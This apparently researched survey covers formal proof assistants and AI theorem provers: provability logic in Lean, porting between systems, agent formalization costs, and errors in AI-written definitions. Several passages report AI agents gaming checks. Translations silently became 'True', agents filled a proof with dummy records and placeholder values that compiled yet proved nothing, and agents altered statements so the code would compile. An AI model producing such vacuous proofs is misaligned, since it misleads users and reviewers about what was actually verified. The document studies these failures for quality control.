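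The main theorem also covers theories that are not Σ1-sound. The height of T is the smallest *n* for which T proves □ⁿ⊥, meaning ⊥ with *n* boxes in front, or infinity if no such *n* exists. If the height is infinite, the provability logic of T is GL, and if it is *n*, the logic is GL with □ⁿ⊥ as an extra axiom. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" has height 1, because it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

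### Truth, classification and the remaining gaps

The logic S adds □A → A to GL. If all of T's theorems are true, S proves exactly the formulas whose translations are *true* under every realization, whether or not T proves those translations. Solovay proved this as well, and the Lean project includes it. S does not allow the inference from A to □A, since T's consistency is true but T does not prove it.

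For other theories the answer depends on how T goes wrong.

| Theory T | Axioms added to GL for true statements about T |
|---|---|
| Every theorem is true | □A → A (the logic S) |
| Σ1-sound, but some theorem is false | ¬□⊥, and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) (the logic D) |
| Not Σ1-sound, infinite height | ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every *n* (the logic A) |
| Finite height *n* | □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ and ¬□ⁿ⊥ |

Beklemishev's classification theorem is more general. For any theory U in the language of arithmetic, it describes the logic made up of the formulas about provability in T for which U proves every translation. This logic always has one of four forms, defined using GL, D, S and a set of heights of certain countermodels. An essential part of the proof shows that no such logic lies strictly between A and D or strictly between D and S.

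The Lean project includes a proof of this theorem without `sorry`. Saitou and Noguchi chose the proof strategy and wrote the formal statements, then had Anthropic's Claude write proofs under their direction. Most of this work, together with a reorganization of the whole repository, took about three weeks.

Two related statements still contained `sorry` in September 2026.

- **An example for D.** If T is Σ1-sound, D should be the logic obtained when U is T plus the axioms Prov(σ) → σ for all Σ1 sentences σ. The proof needs the missing partial truth definitions.
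- **Uniform completeness.** Solovay's theorem allows a different realization for each formula that GL does not prove. The uniform version says that a single realization works for all of them.

### Proof theory and richer logics

Rocq users have concentrated on the structure of proofs in GL. A sequent calculus may include a cut rule, which lets a proof use a lemma and then discard it. Cut elimination removes uses of this rule, so that every formula in the proof is a subformula of the conclusion. Logicians long disagreed about whether a standard cut-elimination procedure for GL always terminates. Saitou and Noguchi report that Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito formalized a different termination argument, due to Brighton, in Rocq. The Lean project uses Kripke models to prove that a cut-free proof exists, but gives no procedure for converting a proof with cuts into one without them.

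Férée and colleagues formalized uniform interpolation for GL in Rocq in 2024. For a provable implication A → B, ordinary interpolation may need a different interpolant for each B, whereas a uniform interpolant depends only on A and on the letters that B may share with it. While formalizing Bílková's published proof, they found it was incomplete, and their Rocq version contains a corrected construction.

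Rocq also has cut elimination for versions of GL based on intuitionistic logic, which omits the law of excluded middle. These versions are relevant to Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA. In a preprint first posted in 2022, Mojtahedi announced a solution to the long-standing problem of finding Heyting arithmetic's provability logic. The preprint was still under review when Saitou and Noguchi wrote, and they hope to check its argument formally.

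The Lean project covers two other logics close to GL, Grz and GL.3, and includes an arithmetical completeness theorem for each. Grz is the logic that results when □A is read as "A is provable and true". GL.3 adds an axiom to GL that makes the accessible worlds form a single line, and it is complete for PA when every propositional letter stands for a sentence built from consistency statements.

Coverage is much thinner for logics with more operators. Japaridze's logic GLP has infinitely many boxes, each for a different notion of provability, and is useful for measuring the strength of theories. GLP is not sound and complete for any class of Kripke frames, so the methods used for GL do not carry over directly. Saitou and Noguchi list Rocq formalizations of simpler relatives, including a calculus without propositional letters and one with quantifiers and a single modality, but none of GLP itself.

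Interpretability logic adds to provability logic an operator for "T plus A interprets T plus B". Rovira proved in Agda which conditions on models correspond to certain axioms. Saitou and Noguchi have proved similar results in Lean for some weak systems, but not completeness for models or arithmetical completeness. Proving arithmetical completeness would first require formalizing interpretability between theories, which is still missing.

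## Results divided between Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and the HOL systems

Several of the results described so far were formalized outside Lean. Balbach's theory of inductive inference is in Isabelle, uniform interpolation for GL is in Rocq, and the practical prover for GL is in HOL Light. A Lean user cannot import any of them, because the systems use different logics, define the same objects differently and build on different libraries. Porting a large result used to take years, but in 2026 AI agents ported about 149,000 lines of Rocq to Lean in six weeks.

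### Different logics

Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light use higher-order logic, in which a type can depend on other types, as "list of real numbers" does, but not on a number. Lean, Rocq and Agda use dependent type theory, which allows a type such as "vector of *n* real numbers" for each *n*.

HOL Light works around the restriction by representing the dimension as a type, so ℝ³ uses a type with three elements. A theorem can cover all such types, but a formula cannot quantify over types, which rules out ordinary induction on the dimension. Dependent types cause a different problem, which *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (Paulson, 2025) gives as a reason for preferring simpler types. A proof that *i* = *j* does not make T(*i*) and T(*j*) the same type, so the user has to convert a vector of length *m* + *n* to use it as a vector of length *n* + *m*.

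Unlike Rocq, HOL Light has classical logic and a choice operator built in. Blanqui and Gontard therefore needed three extra axioms to bring HOL Light's theorems into Rocq (*Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, 2026). Those axioms contradict the universal-program axiom that some Rocq work on synthetic computability adds, so a user cannot safely combine the two.

Even Lean and Rocq, which have similar logics, differ in ways that affect proofs. Rocq accepts definitions of infinite data, such as an endless sequence of program events, that Lean 4.33 does not. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced such sequences with functions from the natural numbers to events. In Lean, two functions with the same values are equal, but Rocq does not automatically treat two infinite sequences with the same entries as equal. The team therefore had to check every use of equality between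 sequences.

### One definition in two systems

Real numbers show how much work it takes to match a single definition. HOL Light starts with functions *f* on the natural numbers for which some constant B satisfies

|*m* · *f*(*n*) − *n* · *f*(*m*)| ≤ B(*m* + *n*) for all *m* and *n*.

This makes *f*(*n*)/*n* converge, and *f* represents the limit. For example, rounding *n*√2 down to a whole number gives a function that represents √2. Two functions represent the same number if their values never differ by more than some constant. These functions give the nonnegative reals, and differences between pairs of nonnegative reals give the negative ones. Rocq's standard library instead builds its classical real numbers on top of constructive ones.

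Blanqui and Gontard proved that the HOL Light and Rocq constructions of the real numbers both give ordered fields in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Any two such fields are isomorphic, so a HOL Light theorem about real numbers can become a theorem about Rocq's real numbers. Vectors and limits needed further work because Rocq's MathComp-Analysis library has its own definitions of them.

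| Notion | HOL Light | MathComp-Analysis | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*-dimensional vectors | Indexed by a type with *n* elements | Matrices with one row and *n* columns | A proof that the two types are equal |
| Size of a vector | Euclidean length | Largest absolute coordinate | A new definition of Euclidean length, and bounds relating the two |
| Limits | Metric nets | Filters | For sequences of vectors, both reduce to the usual definition |

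The ratio test says that a series converges if, from some point on, each term has size at most *c* times that of the previous term, for some *c* below 1. This condition can hold for one of the two measures of size, Euclidean length and largest coordinate, and fail for the other, even though both agree about which series converge. For example, if one term is (1, 1) and the next is (1.2, 0), the Euclidean length falls from 1.41 to 1.2, but the largest coordinate rises from 1 to 1.2. Transferring this one theorem took about 500 lines of alignment proofs.

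KL divergence would need similar care, since it is a real number in Isabelle but can be ∞ in Mathlib.

### Exporting proofs

Blanqui and Gontard used Dedukti, a small language that can express the rules of many logics. Each system then needs only a translator to Dedukti and one from it, instead of a separate translator for every other system. *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic* (Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen, 2026) lists tools that export libraries from Rocq, HOL Light, PVS, Matita and OpenTheory, an exchange format for the HOL systems.

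A direct translation would give Rocq users theorems about copies of HOL Light's types. To replace a copy with Rocq's own type, one proves that Rocq's type satisfies the equations that define the HOL Light type. HOL Light's later proofs rely only on those equations, so they still work. Blanqui and Gontard automated much of this. Their tactic for recursive functions worked in 71 of 72 cases, though some needed extra steps.

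They used about 8,000 lines of such proofs to translate more than 20,000 theorems, mainly in analysis and logic. Many of these were already in Rocq, but some are new, including the ratio test. The proofs for the main analysis library take up 91 gigabytes, and Rocq needed 21 hours to check them, or several days when the translation used MathComp's definitions. The published package therefore contains only definitions and statements, with a script that regenerates the proofs, so users who don't run the script have to trust that someone else has checked them.

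Translating from Rocq to HOL Light is much harder, because nobody knows how to eliminate dependent types in general. Exporting from Lean has only just begun. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) presents the first translation of a large part of Lean's logic. Its correctness proof requires each term to have essentially one type, which researchers are still trying to prove for all of Lean. The prototype has handled test files and small mathematical libraries, so it cannot yet transfer Mathlib's probability theory to another system.

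Systems with the same logic can import proofs more directly, by replaying each inference. According to Wang and colleagues, Obua and Skalberg imported HOL4 proofs into Isabelle this way in 2006. HOL4's theory of Kolmogorov complexity should therefore be easier to move to Isabelle than to Lean. Moving a library to a new version of the same system can also be difficult. Mathlib's move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 used an automatic translator, followed by extensive manual repair.

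### Proving a theorem again

Paulson's work on Ramsey numbers shows how much effort a second formalization takes when a person writes it. The Ramsey number R(*k*) is the smallest *n* such that, however one colours the lines between *n* points red or blue, some *k* of the points have only one colour between them. For example, R(3) = 6. A result from 1935 implies that R(*k*) is below 4^*k*, and in March 2023 Campos and colleagues announced a proof of a bound with a constant slightly smaller than 4. Bhavik Mehta formalized the proof in Lean 3 within five months.

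Paulson then formalized it in Isabelle, working from the paper and consulting Mehta's proof when stuck. This took 251 days and about 12,500 lines. After compression, the formal text was 5.6 times as long as the original, while a factor of 4 is more common.

Paulson mainly took ideas from Mehta's development. One step in the paper wrongly assumes that a binomial coefficient is convex as a function of a real number. Mehta had replaced it with a convex function that agrees with it at whole numbers, and Paulson did the same. Paulson also borrowed the details of a lower bound that the paper mentions in one sentence, and a way to remove a hidden dependence on *k* near the end. With help from one of the paper's authors, Paulson repaired an error in the proofs of two theorems.

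Much of the proof consists of estimates, for which Isabelle has good automation. Paulson used a tool for limits and growth rates 60 times and one for verified numerical calculation 30 times. A line-by-line translation from Lean would have missed these shortcuts. The theorem also needs no dependent types, so moving from Lean's logic to Isabelle's caused little difficulty.

### Translation by language models

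*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five language models on translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. The models had one attempt at each file and no chance to correct errors. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced translations that the target system accepted for 29.1% of the statement files and 10.5% of the proof files. Its success rate for proofs was 29.7% on self-contained files and 5.2% on files from real libraries. Having the same logic in both systems made little difference, so unfamiliar lemmas and conventions seem to be a bigger obstacle than differences in logic.

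Lean's acceptance of a statement is also weak evidence that the statement was translated correctly. Lean accepted 322 translated competition problems, and an automatic check proved 174 of them equivalent to the reference versions. The other 148 may be wrong, or the check may have been too weak to prove them equivalent.

Agents that can correct their work do far better. Wang and colleagues ported CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its assembly output behaves as the C program should. One expert directed agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra from August 11 to September 24, 2026, whereas a large group had needed several years to port Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs.

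The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later. Other agents then compared these with the Rocq originals and found that 1,091 statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. Earlier builds had not exposed the problem, and the main build did not include the translated files. Review and repair used about 59% of the 83.5 billion recorded tokens.

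The agents started on most of the proofs only after that. They completed 4,437 of 4,908 automatically and the other 471 in sessions guided by the expert. The expert rarely helped with the mathematics, and only three of 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The Lean version has about 392,000 lines, nearly 30% of which are general foundations and a floating-point arithmetic library, which the agents also had to port.

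Nobody has proved that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones. In the last review of the list of theorems to prove, 25 of 166 units had no accepted result, and the expert decided to go ahead. The strongest evidence that the definitions match is that both compilers produced identical code for 18,807 programs at all nine intermediate stages the team compared. This kind of test works for compilers because they are programs, but most definitions in learning theory cannot run, so porting them would depend much more on careful review or on proofs that the new definitions have the expected properties.

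### Why most AI provers use Lean

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names six leading earlier systems. Five write proofs in Lean: AlphaProof, Seed-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2. The sixth, AlphaGeometry, uses its own language for geometry. The paper presents a Lean prover, so its selection is not neutral, but it includes some of the best-known systems.

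Yang, Poesia and colleagues report in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) that Lean had become popular among mathematicians and that Mathlib had 161,483 theorems. Lean also had tools for extracting training data and connecting models to the proof assistant, while developers were only beginning to build tools that also covered Rocq and Isabelle. These advantages probably helped draw AI developers to Lean. Existing AI provers now produce training data for new ones. Leang and colleagues assembled about 800,000 Lean-checked training examples, largely by having open models write Lean statements and proofs. A team working on Isabelle would need comparable models to use the same method.

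Test problems are more widely available than provers. Wu and colleagues found 316 problems from miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, in all four systems they studied.

Whether Lean itself is easier for AI is less clear. On average, the five models succeeded in 17.6% of attempts to translate statements from Lean to Isabelle, but in only 4.3% from Isabelle to Lean. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern with agents. They gave three models 24 hours each to make the code that CompCert produces run faster, once in Rocq and once in Lean, while keeping the correctness proof intact.

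| Model | Reduction in running time, Rocq | Reduction in running time, Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% |

These figures are for 29 small programs. On a second set of programs, Kimi did slightly better in Rocq. Each model had only one run per system, and the two versions of the compiler are organized differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the proof assistant.

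AI also works well outside Lean. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an AI assistant that wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq in days under human guidance; a closely related proof had taken experts months. Claude's Agda proof of Chaitin's theorem is another example. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) introduces MiniLang, a proof language easier for models to learn than Isabelle's own. Its developers translated about 85% of the AFP into MiniLang, and models trained on the result did 29% better on a benchmark of Isabelle theorems.

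### One system or several

A single dominant system would save much duplicated work. For example, people have proved McDiarmid's inequality in both Isabelle and Lean, and neither proof is directly usable in the other system. Having everything in one place matters most for subjects that combine several theories, such as Solomonoff induction, and would also let AI provers learn from every new proof.

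The main argument for using several systems is that they provide independent checks. Paulson thinks two formalizations in different systems leave little room for doubt about the Ramsey bound. Lean's alternative kernels protect against a bug in one checker, but they all check the same definitions. Someone who rewrites the definitions from scratch may notice a mistake in them. A port offers less protection because a faithful translation preserves any mistakes in the definitions.

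Different logics also suit different work. Rocq allows computability proofs without a model of computation, but Lean's axioms would make such proofs meaningless. Isabelle's simpler types help its automation.

If results are easy to port, there is less reason to use a single system, since a result proved in one can be moved to another. However, each port creates a second copy to maintain, and the two can diverge as their libraries change.

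## How much AI provers depend on existing definitions and lemmas

Porting is one way to fill a gap in a library, and proving the missing results from scratch is another. AI systems now do both. The argument that library gaps nevertheless limit AI provers has three premises:

1. Nobody can state a theorem formally until someone has defined the notions in it.
2. A prover finds a proof more often when the lemmas it needs already exist.
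3. Filling a gap costs more than a user can afford.

The conclusion depends most on the premise about how hard it is to add missing definitions and lemmas. If they are easy to add, their absence creates more work but does not limit what a prover can do.

### How provers use a library

Libraries are a source of training data for AI provers. The toolkit *LeanDojo* (2023) extracts proof steps from Mathlib, together with the goal at each step. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that LeanDojo became the default environment for machine learning in Lean. In 2024, Yang and colleagues saw the scarcity of good data as a major obstacle to AI in advanced mathematics, but expected proof assistants to help because their feedback can serve as training data. Provers now generate such data on a large scale. The training data for the prover *OProver* (2026) includes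 6.86 million checked proofs, over 20 times the number of declarations in Mathlib in February 2026.

Provers also look up lemmas while they work. ReProver, the prover released with LeanDojo, selects a few relevant-looking lemmas from those available at a given point and gives them to a language model along with the goal. Without this help, a model has to produce lemma names from memory and may invent them. Leang and colleagues list unknown names, typically those of invented theorems, among seven common types of error in failed attempts. A prover may also be unable to use a real lemma if it belongs to a separate project. The projects in Ilin's archive originally used versions of Lean from a pre-release of 4.6.0 to 4.34.0, so a prover could not have imported them all together before someone updated them.

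Newer systems search for lemmas, write a proof, compile it, read the error messages and try again. OProver adds each newly checked proof to the collection it searches. *VALG* (2026) mentions two other provers, LEGO-Prover and DreamProver, that build their own libraries of lemmas from one problem to the next.

Saving checked lemmas makes long proofs much easier to complete. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas and a model proves each one with probability 0.9 per attempt. If it writes the whole proof at once, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If it keeps each lemma that the checker accepts and retries only the others, it needs about 111 single-lemma attempts on average.

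### Stating a theorem

Lean rejects a statement that contains an undefined name, but the definition need not come from a library. A user can write it in the same file as the theorem. Zhang and colleagues defined covering numbers for their learning theory project AI4SLT in about ten lines. Other definitions take much more work. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is about the sentence Con(T), so Saitou and Noguchi had to arithmetize provability before they could state it.

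Mathlib can also have the definitions needed to state a theorem but lack the lemmas needed to prove it. Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is roughly that *n* points in the plane have few pairs exactly 1 apart. Stating it requires only finite sets and distances, which Mathlib has. OpenAI's 2026 disproof uses deep algebraic number theory, most of which Mathlib lacks.

Provers generally take the formal statement as given, according to *VALG*. A person or another AI system therefore has to supply any missing definitions first.

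### Unfamiliar lemmas and missing ones

Early experiments tested whether provers could use lemmas that were new to them. LeanDojo's benchmark has 98,734 theorems from Mathlib. In its harder version, the test theorems rely on lemmas that no training proof used, so a prover cannot succeed just by copying earlier uses of them. In 2024 Hu, Zhu and Welleck introduced miniCTX, which has 762 theorems from real Lean projects and textbooks and requires a prover to work with definitions and lemmas from an unfamiliar context. The lemmas exist in both tests, so the results don't measure how provers perform when lemmas are missing.

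*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test on learning theory. It consists of 4,937 problems cut from the proofs in two Lean libraries, one on optimization and the other Sonoda and colleagues' project on Rademacher complexity. In 3,924 of these, the prover has to replace a single line of an existing proof, and in the rest it has to replace three or five lines. The best prover tested solved 27% of the problems on the first attempt and 63% within 32 attempts.

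For problems that require specific lemmas, they also gave the provers a list of 10 or 20 candidates that mixed the correct lemmas with random ones. The table shows success rates within 32 attempts for some of the provers.

| Prover | No list | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, writing the proof directly | 58.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, reasoning in words first | 37.9% | 47.7% | 46.7% |
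| Goedel-Prover | 39.0% | 41.1% | 39.5% |
| STP | 57.7% | 56.4% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gained about 10 percentage points from a list of 10. The other six provers changed by about 2 points or less. STP, the best prover on the full benchmark, did slightly worse with a list. FormalML attributes this to a lack of examples with such lists in STP's training data.

The lemmas in this experiment existed whether or not the prover received a list of them, so it does not measure the effect of a missing lemma. The results by proof length are more relevant, because a prover that lacks a lemma has to prove it too, which makes the whole proof longer. With 128 attempts, STP solved 55.5% of the three-line problems and 33.4% of the five-line ones. This comparison is indirect, since the five-line problems may be harder for other reasons.

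These provers were small models from 2025 and earlier, and newer systems are much stronger, at least on competition problems. In mid-2026, OProver solved 93.3% of the problems in miniF2F, and Leang and colleagues' prover solved 93.0%. On PutnamBench, a harder set of university competition problems, they solved 11.3% and 13.8%. Two agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). But competition problems rarely need definitions that Mathlib lacks, so these scores are little evidence of how well the systems work when definitions are missing. The scores may not carry over to learning theory either, since provers ranked differently on FormalML than on miniF2F.

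In AI4SLT, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 70% of the time on a real project when their instructions did not point to existing lemmas. First-attempt failures fell to about 15% with a structured task description that gave the exact statement, the names and locations of useful lemmas, a step-by-step plan, and limits on what the agent could change. The improvement therefore cannot be attributed to the lemma list alone, and Zhang and colleagues add that current models may no longer need that list.

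In one case the list was not enough, because the agent also needed an idea for the proof. It was asked to extend the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality to a larger class of functions. The first description suggested an argument based on Fatou's lemma, but Mathlib's version of the lemma requires nonnegative functions, and *t* ln *t* is negative between 0 and 1. The second description named the relevant convergence lemmas, but the agent still failed. The third separated out part of the argument. The fourth explained how to avoid the negative values by shifting the function and gave some technical details. With that description, the agent succeeded on its first attempt.

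The premise about lemmas is therefore plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. To test it that way, researchers would have to give the same prover the same theorem twice, once with a lemma in the library and once without.

### When agents prove the missing lemmas

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, built by the three AI4SLT researchers and two others, that needs much less supervision. It takes a research paper and formal statements of the theorems to prove. One agent writes an outline in Lean with a `sorry` in place of each proof, and a second checks that the main statements match the targets. Other agents then prove the lemmas in parallel, each changing only its own part of the file, and another repairs the outline when they report a problem.

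LeanMarathon used GPT-5.5 to prove all seven target theorems from two number theory papers, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. Its agents proved 258 lemmas and theorems in total for about $1,070 at API prices, or roughly $4 each. This excludes the time people spent developing the system and preparing the statements.

The proof for one of the seven, known as Erdős problem 1196, needed the fact that the Dirichlet eta function is increasing. Mathlib lacked both this fact and the comparison of Gamma distributions from which the paper derives it. Over five rounds, the agents identified these missing facts as the obstacle, added them to the outline and proved them. The whole run cost $189. Aristotle, a commercial prover, worked on the same paper for more than 24 hours without proving the theorem, and reported essentially the same obstacle.

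Agents can also build on what they have already proved. For two more theorems from the same paper, the team started from the finished formalization of problem 1196. The agents kept all 59 of its definitions and lemmas unchanged and added 145 more. The team did not also run the system from scratch, so how much work this saved is unknown.

Much of the extra work in formalization was on standard facts. The paper's proof for problem 1217 takes about 62 lines, but the formal version needed about 84 definitions and lemmas, 22 of them for the phrase "an induction gives" alone. The expansion was greatest where the paper relies on standard probability and analysis, so a fuller library would probably have saved the most work there.

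How the agents work together can matter as much as the library. An earlier version of LeanMarathon spent about twelve days on the other paper without proving any of its four target theorems. The team then let the repairing agent read the original proof and stopped other agents from giving up on a lemma just because its proof would be long. The new version finished in about three days.

### What other projects cost

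| Project | Result | Work by people | Reported cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4SLT | About 30,000 lines of learning theory | Planned and supervised the proofs | About 500 hours of supervision |
| Saitou and Noguchi | Classification of provability logics, and a reorganized repository | Chose the strategy and wrote the statements | About three weeks |
| VML | A result in mathematical physics | One mathematician guided the agent | Ten days |
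| LeanMarathon, problem 1196 | One theorem | Supplied the paper and the statement | $189 and 11.5 hours |
| LeanMarathon, Erdős–Graham paper | Four theorems | Supplied the paper and the statements | $257 and 11.6 hours |
| LeanMarathon, problems 164 and 1217 | Two theorems | Supplied the paper and the statements | $624 and 40.7 hours |

The hours for LeanMarathon cover only the longest chain of dependent agent work and exclude time spent waiting for automatic checks. The projects differ too much in difficulty to compare directly, but each took far less than years of expert work.

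The agent in AI4SLT needed human help with most of the library's definitions and theorems. Zhang and colleagues report that it handled about 15% alone, about 30% from a sketch and about 40% from a complete proof in words. People had to intervene in the remaining 15%, either because a statement was false or because the original strategy did not work. The slow part was usually writing out an argument that a textbook gives in one sentence.

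Saitou and Noguchi gave Claude an extensive library of their own earlier proofs to build on. They also told Claude how to approach individual proofs, for example by induction on the structure of a formula. A logician writing such an induction on paper works out a few typical cases and omits the rest, but a proof assistant requires all of them. Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in people writing out these cases, so they left them to Claude.

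Some AI formalizations are much larger. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean on the densest packings of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For 8 dimensions it started from a plan people had prepared, and for 24 dimensions it started from the original paper.

### Gaps that are still expensive

LeanMarathon failed on the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. Its rules do not allow agents to assume a missing theorem as an axiom, and the required number theory was too far from anything in Mathlib. The agents defined a number field as a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, but the code proved nothing about actual number fields. The later geometric steps needed those, so the run stalled.

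Other systems formalized the disproof by assuming part of the missing theory. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two earlier results from the literature. A separate version by Aleph Prover has about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two results. Both proofs are therefore conditional on results that have not yet been formalized.

Once someone has filled a gap, others can use the work even if it never enters Mathlib. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (October 2026), a project on a related problem, copies 70 files unchanged from one of OpenAI's Lean proofs and builds its own theorems on them.

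The premise about cost is therefore no longer generally true. Agents can supply a missing lemma, or a chain of them, for a few hundred dollars, and a small team can build a substantial theory in weeks or months. The premise may still hold when a proof depends on a whole undeveloped field, at least for a user who wants one theorem and will not accept unproved assumptions. Existing definitions and lemmas still save work, but their absence usually delays a proof rather than preventing it.

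People still have to check new definitions even when AI writes all the proofs. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that reduces the number of declarations a person has to check for the main theorem on Brownian motion from 227 to 14, but it assumes that Mathlib's own definitions are correct. Saitou and Noguchi also had an AI system formalize a proof that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. The code has no `sorry` and no added axioms, but people were still checking its definitions and statements in September 2026, so Saitou and Noguchi did not count it among their results.

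## Whether AI-written definitions mean what they should

The AI-written proof about Goodstein sequences passed Lean's checks, but Saitou and Noguchi are right not to count it as a result until people have checked its definitions. Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In reviews from 2025 and 2026, people rejected about 4% to 40% of AI-translated statements, depending on the system and the material. The newest models seem to make far fewer mistakes. But most of these tests use concepts that Mathlib already defines, whereas learning theory often needs new definitions.

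### A definition that makes learning trivial

PAC learnability requires a learner that works for every distribution and every target. Suppose an AI system writes this instead (with some type annotations left out):

```lean
def Learnable (H : Set (X → Bool)) : Prop :=
  ∀ ε > 0, ∀ δ > 0, ∃ m : ℕ, ∀ D, ∀ c ∈ H,
    ∃ A : (Fin m → X × Bool) → (X → Bool), failure A D c ε ≤ δ

theorem learnable_of_finite_vc (h : vcDim H < ⊤) : Learnable H
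```

Here `failure A D c ε` is the probability that the learner `A`, given `m` examples from `D` labelled by `c`, returns a hypothesis with error above `ε`. Because `∃ A` comes after `∀ c`, a proof can use a different learner for each target `c`, such as the one that ignores the data and returns `c`, which has error 0. Every class is then learnable from no examples, and the proof never uses the assumption about VC dimension. Moving `∃ A` in front of `∀ D` fixes the definition.

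Several other faults can also get past the kernel:

- No object satisfies the hypotheses. If an author forgets to require δ > 0, a theorem may assume a learner whose failure probability is at most −1. Any conclusion follows.
- A special case has a general name. The uniform convergence theorem in FLT_Proofs appears to cover every class of finite VC dimension, but its measurability assumption excludes intervals on the real line.
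- The hard step is an assumption. FormalSLT's Bernstein-style PAC-Bayes bound, for example, assumes a bound on an exponential moment.
- An undefined expression has a default value. In Lean, the supremum of an unbounded set of natural numbers is 0. If someone defines VC dimension as such a supremum, the class of all yes-or-no functions on the natural numbers has dimension 0 instead of infinity.

Number types cause similar trouble. Yanahama and Sannai point out that Lean reads 3/2 without a type annotation as division of natural numbers, which gives 1. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, attributes 103 faults (35%) to such subtleties.

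### How often translations go wrong

Automatic judges can accept far too many translations. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compared one such judge with human reviewers on competition problems. The judge accepted 97.5% of the translations by the model Herald, while the reviewers accepted 62.7%. For another model, Kimina, the judge accepted 98.4% and the reviewers 90.6%.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested eight systems on 227 statements from textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. Their own agent, based on GPT-5.2, could search for lemmas and use Lean's error messages to correct its code. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of those were wrong. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the improvement in compiling. But nearly half of that improvement came from translations that failed the test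 for meaning, since an agent can get code to compile by changing the statement.

Newer models did much better with a single attempt. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 translations that compiled, written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only 4. The reviewers were also AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, though the team had first tested the review procedure against human verdicts.

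*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes whole research papers. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared 494 items from 20 papers with the originals and found 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21, from seven of the papers, misstated the original even though their code compiled and had no missing proofs. The system can revise a statement while trying to prove it, and restricting the original claim may make the proof possible.

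### What each check catches

The table applies the usual checks to the faulty definition of learnability.

| Check | Result for the faulty definition | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing axioms | Finds nothing | Any fault in a definition or hypothesis |
| Proving equivalence with a correct definition | No proof exists | A mistake that both definitions share |
| Proving known consequences | Finite VC dimension implies learnability, but the converse is false | Faults that do not affect the chosen consequences |
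| Testing on examples | The class of all functions on the natural numbers is wrongly learnable | Cases nobody tried |
| Human reading | A careful reader sees that `A` may depend on `c` | Subtle faults, especially in long code |

A failed search for an equivalence proof is weak evidence of a fault. *Beyond Compilation* paired 40 expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same statements. An automatic search proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent. It succeeded for all 46 pairs that were identical after normalization, but for only 67 of the 137 that expressed the statement differently.

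Software can do some of the testing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) presents tools that look for impossible hypotheses and counterexamples, but notes that many defects can't be found without understanding the mathematics, which these tools don't. A linter that reports unused hypotheses would flag `h` in the learnability theorem, but would miss it if the proof mentioned `h` without needing it.

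AI judges are useful for screening. In *Beyond Compilation*, a translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 translations by another system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 it accepted. But two AI judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

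Human reviewers disagree too. In that sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. One translation stated only that the map sending *x* to (*x*, 1) is injective. In Lean, the map's type already guarantees that it respects multiplication, but the reviewers disagreed over whether a property guaranteed by the type counts as stated. Two rejected the translation and one accepted it.

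Reading every declaration in a large project is impractical. Yanahama and Sannai's tool starts from a theorem's statement and follows the definitions it depends on, but skips whatever appears only in proofs. This cut the number of declarations to read by an average of 94% to 99% in three projects consisting mostly of proofs, but by an average of only 27% in a cryptography project with many definitions. A new theory of learning, with its own definitions of learners, errors and complexity measures, could also leave a lot to read.

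### The Goodstein experiment

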